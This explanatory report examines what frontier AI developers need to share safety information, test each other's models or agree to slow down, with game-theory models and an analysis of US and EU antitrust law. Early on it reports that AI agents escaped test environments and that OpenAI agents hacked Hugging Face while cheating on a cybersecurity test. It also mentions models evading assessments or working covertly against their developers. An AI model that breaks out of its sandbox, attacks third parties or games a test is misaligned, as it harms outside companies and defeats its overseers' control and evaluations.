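# The institutions AI developers need before they can cooperate on safety

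## What AI developers would exchange, and why they do not do it freely

Frontier developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The five main ones in the West are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the Muse models) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Grok). All five compete for customers and for a small pool of researchers, and each does most of its safety work in private.

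AI developers' systems, however, fail in similar ways. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own by using software) had broken out of closed test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

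A large part of the case for cooperation is the hope that an early warning from one company to the others would prevent some escapes like these, though nobody can say how many it would have prevented. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that developers who share incidents avoid repeating each other's mistakes, and that developers who test each other's models catch what the maker's own staff overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already provides a venue for some of this.

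### Three exchanges, and a promise that goes further

Incident data are records of events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its authorised scope. The closest thing to a working exchange is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the three kinds of information it covers: vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The list does not explicitly include reports of what a developer's own agent did wrong, although much of that information might fit into one of the three categories.

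In joint testing, one developer, or a tester acting for several, runs safety tests on another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted this in 2025. They later discussed a firmer arrangement, which The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The proposed contract would be legally binding, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Each company would access the other's commercial models through an API, the software connection that paying customers use, and neither would keep the data from the tests.

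Mutual verification means that developers check, directly or through a third party, that each keeps a safety commitment. The closest instance so far is two separate arrangements. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic cannot block publication but can ask METR to redact information in categories fixed beforehand, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR and three other assessors. Each company can therefore read what METR publishes about the other. But neither has promised the other anything, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies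 still have considerable control over what the outsiders see.

A pacing agreement requires far more of its members, who agree to slow or time the development or release of more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version with checkpoints, in which a developer could not advance or sell a model that reached a set level of capability without evidence of specific safety properties.

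A developer that shares an incident report gives up a piece of information, but one that keeps a pacing agreement may give up months of sales and perhaps its lead. Without verification, it cannot see whether its rival has really slowed down, so it needs verification in place before it can sensibly begin to slow down itself.

The companies seem to treat cooperation on safety and a slowdown as separate matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held talks for several weeks in late summer 2026 that appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, which would bind companies whether or not they trusted their rivals.

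### What counts as a minimal institution

An institution here means a rule or body that shapes what others can expect. Examples include contracts, statutes, unwritten rules that everybody keeps, and non-profits that receive reports and pass them on under known conditions. A formal organisation is not an institution in this sense if no company acts differently because of it.

A minimal institution is a rule, agreement or body that a given safety exchange needs in order to start or last. One way to test whether something qualifies is to imagine the exchange without it. Better evidence comes from cases in which companies went ahead without it, or stopped the exchange when they lost it.

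AI developers can hold talks on safety without a waiver from antitrust law, the law against collusion between competitors. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the companies did not need one to work together on safety, according to Asianet Newsable. By then, their talks had run for weeks without one. A pacing agreement might still require a waiver. Amodei thinks that governments may need to grant limited exemptions.

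An exchange between developers can start without what it needs to last. Two chief executives who like each other can start one on goodwill, but it may end when one of them leaves. Evidence about what developers need is also rarely clear, because a company that says it cannot share without legal protection may simply not want to share.

### Why each developer holds back

Suppose two developers each have a file of incidents and must decide once, at the same time, whether to share it. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each developer does, with the developer's own result first and its rival's second.

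| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer that withholds its safety record while its rival shares gets 5, because it learns from the rival's failures, fixes the same faults in its own models and keeps its own record from customers and courts. The rival gets 0, because it has exposed itself and learned nothing. Developers have reason to worry about the courts. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

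If the rival shares, the firm gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the firm gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. The firm therefore does better by withholding, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both withhold and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if a firm that withholds while its rival shares gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers punish secrecy. If the rival withholds, the firm should still withhold, since it gets 1 rather than 0. But if the rival shares, the firm now does better by sharing, since it gets 3 rather than 2. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both sharing and both withholding are now stable outcomes, and which one the firms reach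 depends on what each believes the other will do.

Let *p* measure the firm's trust in its rival, as the probability it assigns to the rival sharing. Sharing is worth 3*p* on average, and withholding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so sharing is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. With the original 5 in the table, withholding is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is more than 3*p* for any *p*. Trust therefore cannot make sharing the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. It slightly increases the incentive to withhold, because the extra gain from withholding, *p* + 1, grows as the firm becomes surer that its rival will share.

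This way of setting up the problem comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper the three wrote at OpenAI. To "cooperate", in their usage, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and a company can do so while competing as hard as ever on everything else. They were not writing about shared files, but their condition carries over. If *a* is the payoff when both cooperate, *b* that of a lone cooperator, *c* that of a lone defector and *d* the payoff when both defect, a company should cooperate when

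*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from it, one for each letter. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), illustrates them mostly with examples from other industries. The last column of the table below is calculated from the invented payoffs and does not come from either text.

| Factor | What changes | Illustration from OpenAI | Enough by itself to turn the dilemma into an assurance game? |
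|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies commit publicly to a high safety standard | No |
| Shared upside | The 3 rises | Fraud and risk staff from different firms compare methods | Yes, once it passes 5 |
| Low exposure | The 0 rises | EU rules demand lead-free solder, so a maker that complies loses little to one that does not | No |
| Low advantage | The 5 falls | A non-standard USB plug fits almost nothing | Yes, once it drops below 3 |
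| Shared downside | The 1 falls | US nuclear operators set up a joint inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident | No |

In the assurance game, sharing must be the better reply to a rival that shares, which depends only on the payoffs of 3 and 5. Raising the 0 above the 1, or lowering the 1 below the 0, produces a different game in which each firm prefers to do the opposite of its rival, so one shares and the other takes advantage.

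Once the firms are in an assurance game, all five factors help. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers the trust required from a half to a third. Lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 1 has the same effect. So does raising the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to a half, or lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to a half. Askell and colleagues note that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but that solutions to an assurance game often fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

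The first thing to consider in designing an exchange is therefore how much a developer gains by withholding while the others share. Askell and colleagues expect this gain to be high when the leading companies are close together, because saving a little time can then change who comes first. Fines, liability for harm and customers who pay less for unsafe products all reduce it. Repeated dealings can too, if a company that cheats expects its rivals to notice and retaliate. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first. Late entrants sometimes do better because they learn from the leader's research and face more settled rules, and in those cases withholding is less tempting from the start.

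The payoff also depends on what the companies exchange. A developer that lets a rival test its commercial models gives away little, because the rival could buy much the same access as a customer. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic got furthest with that kind of deal. Sharing incident files is riskier, and under a pacing agreement, a company that secretly breaks it could win the market. So the same two rivals can be in an assurance game over testing and a prisoner's dilemma over pacing.

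Real companies' behavior is also harder to judge than that of players in a payoff table. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture degrees of cooperation, companies that fall short unintentionally, or rivals that cannot always tell whether a company has fallen short. For example, a developer that reports six of its sixty incidents looks the same to a rival as one that had only six.

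### Four measures of difficulty

Some foundations take an afternoon and others take an act of Congress, so it helps to ask the same four questions of each.

Giving outside evaluators access can take less time than setting up a new organisation. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access on 12 September 2026, and the company had terms for METR's staff the next month. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to open an independent safety body in late 2026 or early 2027, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and in September they were still looking for someone to run it. Government pressure can set a deadline, as when companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials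 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A company can decide on its own to let an evaluator in, and two companies can sign a contract, but an exemption from antitrust law needs Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious threats. Antitrust enforcers may resist an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions, according to Fladgate. He fears that the leading companies would use them to shut out competitors.

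Consent is not enough if the necessary method does not exist. Lawyers know how to write a confidentiality clause, but evaluators find it harder to establish what a model would do outside the test. NDTV Profit notes in its account of Amodei's proposals that powerful models may evade assessments and that methods for looking inside them remain limited. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, has taken on this problem and will examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

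Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, but the three companies behind the planned safety body are going ahead without him. Incident reports pooled by four out of five developers are still useful, and a test of one model is no less valuable because another model's developer refused to take part. But if only four out of five developers observe a slowdown, the fifth gains an advantage by not slowing down for as long as the others keep their word.

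## What competition law already lets rival developers do together

A developer's lawyers will check any exchange with another developer against competition law, which is called antitrust law in the United States. Most exchanges of safety information should pass. The law is far stricter with agreements about what companies will build and when they will sell it. A slowdown looks a lot like a cartel because it needs nearly every leading developer to join.

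### Agreements that restrain trade

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, and the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in a 2026 article on pacing agreements.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that decides on its own to stop work on a model does not break it, even if rivals notice and stop too. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the rival would presumably have to consent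 to its help. The resulting deal might count as an agreement to restrict output.

Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by one of two tests, and the choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, regardless of their effect or purpose. Under the rule of reason, which covers most cases, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

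Courts routinely condemn agreements to limit output because they hurt customers in the same way as price fixing. If the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread, the price of bread goes up even if they never discuss prices. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college sport, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It did not apply the per se rule to the colleges because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules such as the size of the field. AI developers would struggle to use that argument to defend a pause, because each of them can build and sell models without its rivals' agreement.

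### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US government sued a professional body whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. Members could not discuss prices with a potential customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

The trial court saw no need to find out whether it would, and the society lost there and on both appeals. Under the rule of reason, a court considers whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend its agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. It called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also held that engineers do not get an exception just because they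 often work on large projects that affect public safety.

An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives two practical reasons why antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition. They have no expertise in doing so, and once they accepted one such benefit, they might have to accept many others.

Developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous are making an argument similar to the engineers'. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might reject safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. He allows that judges might be more charitable to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues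 that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The engineers' case does not rule out this argument, because it is about competition, but developers would have to prove it with evidence about a disaster that has not happened.

The Supreme Court left room for narrower rules. The engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, and every customer, experienced or not. The Court accepted that ethical norms can promote competition, and the society could still ask for a guideline aimed only at deceptively low bids. An AI safety rule is therefore more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if it addresses one specific danger and leaves the companies to compete on everything else.

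### When an exchange of information becomes evidence

Companies rarely put a cartel agreement in writing, so what rivals told each other and what they did next can become evidence of one. Two developers that tell each other their planned release dates and then both delay will find it hard to show that each decided alone.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a survey in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examines fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate. It focuses on EU law, but Hua and Belfield expect that whatever raises concerns there will probably raise similar ones in the United States. They worry about companies sharing information such as prices, costs, sales volumes, customer lists, product plans and details of research. Rivals can use it to predict each other's moves, and cartel members can use it to catch anyone who cheats.

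Sharing information carries less risk under competition law if the information is already public, old, or combined across several companies. The risk is also lower if the companies sharing it make up only a small part of the market. The leading AI developers cannot rely on this last condition, since Hua and Belfield put the likely threshold at a combined share of 10 percent.

Public statements can also serve as evidence. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged deal to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI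 and Google DeepMind agreed with him.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may fail because agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing to hold back a product, but it took only six days to be filed.

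### Article 101 of the EU treaty

European competition law applies to any company with customers in the EU, so the American developers are subject to both US and EU law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Some, including agreements to limit output, count as restrictions "by object", so the authorities do not have to show any effect. This resembles the per se rule, except that companies can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They have to show that the agreement brings gains in efficiency, restricts competition no more than those gains require, gives consumers a share of the gains, and leaves enough competition in place. Hua and Belfield, who worked from the guidelines in force in 2021, think that a restriction by object would rarely qualify for the exemption and that companies would find it hard to measure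 a gain in safety. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and private claims can exceed the fine.

### Five cases, from safest to riskiest

No court seems to have ruled on any of the five cases below. Their order is based on the doctrine above and on how Felstead, and Hua and Belfield, assess similar arrangements.

| Case | What could restrict competition | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
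| Sending a rival a technical vulnerability report | Almost nothing | Rule of reason, very low risk |
| Pooling anonymised incidents | Details that point to a company's future products | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Testing a rival's unreleased model | Early knowledge of what the rival will sell | Rule of reason, moderate risk |
| Adopting a common release threshold | A shared rule on which products may go on sale | Rule of reason if voluntary, possibly per se if binding |
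| Agreeing to pause | A promise not to develop or sell | Serious risk of per se condemnation |

A developer that tells a rival how to get past the safeguards on the rival's model shares a technical fact without revealing its own plans. Hua and Belfield see no competition risk in a bug report that contains nothing commercially sensitive. Some risk arises if the sender also explains how its own systems found the flaw. This could easily happen when an AI model found it, but the sender can usually leave that explanation out.

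Incident reports are safer to share than plans because they describe the past, but they can still expose a product in development. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. Rivals who received a full report straight afterwards would have learned something about an unreleased OpenAI model. Removing OpenAI's name would not have helped much, because few companies could have been running some 1,200 agents of that kind.

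A company reveals more when it lets a rival test an unreleased model, because the rival's engineers see how the next product performs and may be able to guess when it will go on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Felstead suggests in Lawfare that they may have feared attention from regulators, but this is a guess, and a company has many other reasons to keep its next model away from a competitor.

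If one developer lends staff to another, Hua and Belfield recommend that those staff work only on safety, away from the sales and strategy teams, under contracts that forbid using what they learn for anything else. They still expect some information to leak, as it does when people work side by side. They consider it even riskier to give rivals a private "heads-up" before a release, because this reveals a future plan and gives the companies a chance to agree on a delay.

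Developers might agree on a common release threshold, such as requiring a model that can break into company networks by itself to pass certain tests before anyone sells it. Industries often set technical standards, and competition law usually treats them as helpful. But a release threshold can keep a product off the market, much like an output limit. Hua and Belfield see little risk in voluntary guidance and much more in a norm that forbids a release. They also worry that leading companies could use a vague definition of "dangerous" to hold up a newcomer's product.

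Any common threshold should be a minimum that companies are free to exceed. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined a group of carmakers the equivalent of about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers would risk the same charge if they promised each other to run only the agreed safety tests.

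An agreement to pause carries the most antitrust risk because it is, in form, a promise by competitors not to supply something. Felstead analyzes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. The antitrust risk is small if each developer pauses voluntarily and has promised nothing. If a law requires the pause, the developers do not violate antitrust law by obeying it. But a contract among the developers to pause risks being held illegal per se.

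Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells everybody when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. But one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating all establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. These features also make a pause work, so a developer that sensibly insists on verification before it slows down helps create the evidence a plaintiff would need to challenge the pause in court.

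### What makes an exchange safer

Hua and Belfield most often advise developers to use an independent third party. This body can receive the raw reports, or test the model itself, and pass on only what the other developers need. It has to be independent of the companies that pay for it and open to other developers on objective terms. An intermediary that only relays sensitive information gives no protection. In 2008 an EU court upheld a decision that AC Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had broken competition law by helping an organic peroxides cartel, even though it was not active in that market. Having an independent evaluator test an unreleased model instead of a rival removes most of the antitrust risk, as long as the rival does not receive the full results.

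Delay helps because old information is less useful for predicting what a company will do next. The European Commission generally regards information more than a year old as historic, and Hua and Belfield expect information about AI to age far more quickly. A delay of some months would do little damage to incident statistics but would ruin a vulnerability report, which is most useful before attackers find the flaw. However, vulnerability reports are also the exchange that least needs a delay.

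Aggregation, or combining several companies' figures, hides which company had which problem. It works well for counting how often agents leave their test environments. It works less well after a serious incident, when other developers want to know exactly what went wrong at one company, and it cannot show whether a particular company keeps its promises.

The companies should also decide separately what to do with what they learn. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer, legal counsel at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made a similar point to Clubic about the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. He thinks the developers could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. But he also says that antitrust economists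 look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose, so careful wording gives only limited protection.

### The 1993 research act and the 2014 statement

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives some protection to companies that do research together. Courts must use the rule of reason to judge what companies do in making or carrying out a joint venture contract. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they can limit what a successful plaintiff recovers to actual losses. Antitrust plaintiffs normally recover three times their losses, so notification would save the companies $200 million on a loss of $100 million. Companies that defeat a suit for damages may also recover their legal fees.

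The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead expects it to cover joint work on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A binding contract like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would seem to have the right form to qualify under the Act.

The Act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, and it probably does not cover a pause. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices or sales that the project does not reasonably require. The Act guarantees the rule of reason only when there is a contract, so two researchers who just telephone each other cannot rely on that guarantee. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and follow a process that outsiders can review.

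The Justice Department and the FTC dealt with a similar worry in April 2014, when companies were hesitating to warn each other about cyberattacks. In a joint policy statement, the agencies wrote that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They meant technical information, such as signs of an attack, the signatures of known threats, and defensive measures.

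Reports of model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents can resemble this kind of information, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Discussions of model capabilities, spending on training or release dates are closer to the competitive decisions that the agencies left out. The 2014 statement only describes how two federal agencies intend to use their discretion. A judge may find it persuasive, but it does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

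### Whether present law is enough

Mondaq reports that current and former antitrust officials mostly think existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey rejected a special exemption, though many would welcome guidance. Antitrust doctrine supports the views of both groups when it comes to vulnerability reports, incident pools and carefully designed tests.

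Inside the companies, researchers seem to have much less freedom. The law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let them contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security problems, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A legal review depends on the facts of each case and takes time, so a busy researcher may never ask for one. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they do not cooperate more.

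Outsiders cannot easily check accounts like these. The authors also have a stake in the matter, because they worked on an earlier legislative proposal and support the bill now before Congress. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also hold companies back.

The companies' response to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is better evidence that antitrust concerns discourage cooperation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described large campaigns by Chinese developers to copy their models this way. All three lose from it, so they have a strong commercial reason to share information. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Fear of embarrassment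 explains this less easily than it explains a company's silence about its own accidents.

Some of the caution may be legally justified. Several developers could counter distillation by limiting who gets their new models at first, but Just Security concedes that this could resemble an output limit.

A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of a lawsuit, even one the company would win. A suit could last for years, and federal officials who approve of an exchange cannot stop others from suing over it. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia have told the federal agencies that they oppose exceptions for particular industries and think information sharing needs attention, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

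Lawyers have less official guidance than they once did. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would presume lawful. One of them covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, though Felstead doubts it would have helped frontier developers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026) points out that the agencies had already withdrawn policy statements on healthcare, and that other industries had treated the safety zones for information sharing in those statements as a general guide.

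Current law therefore seems sufficient for exchanges that companies can plan, put into a contract and have their lawyers review for a few weeks. It works badly for a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models and wants to call them the same day, even though the call would probably be lawful. Lawyers have a stronger reason to refuse an agreement to pause, because a court may well find it illegal.

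## Review letters, guidance or an exemption: how to get legal certainty

A developer whose lawyers are worried about an exchange with rivals can ask the Justice Department to review that specific plan, wait for the federal agencies to publish general guidelines, ask Congress for an exemption, or talk to its rivals at meetings the government convenes. The two federal agencies, state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs such as customers can all take it to court. Only a statutory exemption gives it a defence against all three, but that is also the hardest option to get.

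The exemption in the table is the one that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed in July 2026.

| Route | Who must act | Likely time | Against federal agencies | Against states and private plaintiffs | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies, then the Justice Department | A week to many months | Strong comfort from the Justice Department only | None, though a judge may find it persuasive | The department changes its mind |
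| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Many months | Comfort for conduct that fits them | None, though a judge may find them persuasive | The agencies withdraw them |
| Exemption | Congress and the President | Unknown | A defence, unless the Attorney General finds bad faith | A defence that the companies have to prove | Congress repeals it |
| Meetings convened by government | The White House or an agency | Days or weeks | Goodwill | None | Officials stop calling them |

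### Asking about one plan in advance

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge conduct that a firm proposes. The procedure comes from a short federal regulation, section 50.6 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For two developers with a draft contract to test each other's models, it would go like this:

1. They write to the head of the department's Antitrust Division and describe the plan. They must not have started yet, because the division reviews only proposed conduct.
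2. They hand over background data, complete copies of the contract and related documents, and a written account of anything they have agreed orally.
3. The division asks for whatever else it wants and can make its own inquiries.
4. The division replies. It can state its present intention, decline to give a view, or take some other position.
5. The department makes the request and the reply public together. The supporting documents normally follow within 30 days, except for parts that the companies show good reason to keep confidential.

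A favourable letter does not bind the department, which can still sue if it later decides the public interest requires it. But according to the regulation, the department has never brought a criminal case after giving such a letter to companies that had disclosed everything. That matters to executives, who can go to prison for breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The letter does not bind the FTC either, which has its own procedure for advisory opinions.

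The regulation sets no deadline for a reply. Avanci, which runs a platform for licensing wireless patents, applied in November 2019 and received its letter in July 2020. But in March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. They could promise the same for AI security without asking Congress.

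Avanci's letter is also a useful model. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the department found the platform "unlikely to harm competition" and treated the patent owners' freedom to license separately as a key safeguard. Two developers who test each other's models could offer a similar safeguard if each stayed free to release its model whatever the other thought of the results. The approval did not settle the matter permanently, and in November 2022 ICLE and other supporters wrote to the agencies to urge them to keep the same approach.

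The department has approved exchanges much closer to an incident pool. In October 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, that it did not intend to challenge a plan to share cybersecurity information. It gave a similar answer in October 2014 to CyberPoint, a company that wanted to run a platform for sharing cyber threat data.

A testing contract suits this procedure well because it has fixed parties and written terms, and the companies can wait a few months to start. An urgent warning cannot wait that long. An agreement to pause would fit the procedure, but the department would have to say publicly that it did not object to competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

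The companies may not want to apply, because publication would show customers and smaller rivals what the two of them had agreed, and a plaintiff could use the documents as evidence that an agreement existed. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) describes the letter as a more onerous alternative to guidelines, but suggests that the department could make the process easier by encouraging developers to apply.

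Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, came close to doing so in September 2026. According to Mondaq, he said that if anybody at a frontier developer wanted to discuss a concern, "they would get a meeting". The offer is friendly, but a meeting alone would not give a company legal protection it could rely on in court.

### The guidelines of 2000 and the inquiry of 2026

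From 2000 to 2024, companies could read the Justice Department and FTC's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors before deciding whether to ask about a particular plan. The guidelines included a "safety zone" for companies with up to 20 percent of a market. It identified projects that the agencies were unlikely to challenge but, as ICLE points out, gave no immunity. It also excluded agreements that are illegal per se, so even very small developers probably could not have used it for a pause.

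The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024. According to a submission by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a research group that favours free markets, they complained, among other things, that the guidelines did not deal with rapidly changing technologies such as AI. The agencies did not issue a replacement, which left AI companies without general guidelines, although the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information remained in place.

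Two of the FTC's commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and Felstead thinks the agency may therefore be willing to write new guidelines.

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether and how to replace the old text. The submissions disagree about what should qualify a company for protection. ICLE would base it mainly on market share. It wants the 20 percent zone restored and a more generous one of 25 percent for joint research, as in the EU's current rules, with two years' grace for partners who outgrow the limit. This would help small developers who want to do research together, but would do little for an exchange that needs all the market leaders. However, ICLE also asks for a safe harbour for sharing intelligence about cyber threats.

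The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks for safe harbours based on a project's purpose. They would cover work on both AI security and AI safety, including faults such as hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. The institute hopes voluntary industry work will reduce the need for regulation. It also wants the agencies to update the 2014 statement, which does not adequately cover jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

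Neither kind of safe harbour would protect an ordinary pause. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel whom the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes with approval, would exclude naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the project's purpose, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need. To qualify, a joint halt to releases would have to avoid being classed as a naked agreement on output.

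The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines by mid-November 2026. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety in September. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for some. New guidelines could help with tests and incident reports as soon as the agencies issued them. They could not create an exemption, because the agencies can explain how they read the law but only Congress can change it. The agencies could also withdraw new guidelines as suddenly as they withdrew the old ones in 2024, so a company should be careful about relying on them for a ten-year arrangement.

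### What Banks and Schiff would permit

Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, filed their exemption on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The full text is in the Congressional Record (2026). A month earlier, the Republican congressman Latta had proposed nearly the same wording in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

Its supporters call it narrow, and the range of dangers is indeed limited. A company could use the exemption only for AI that might

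- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious consequences for security or public health;
- weaken the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve itself in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these;
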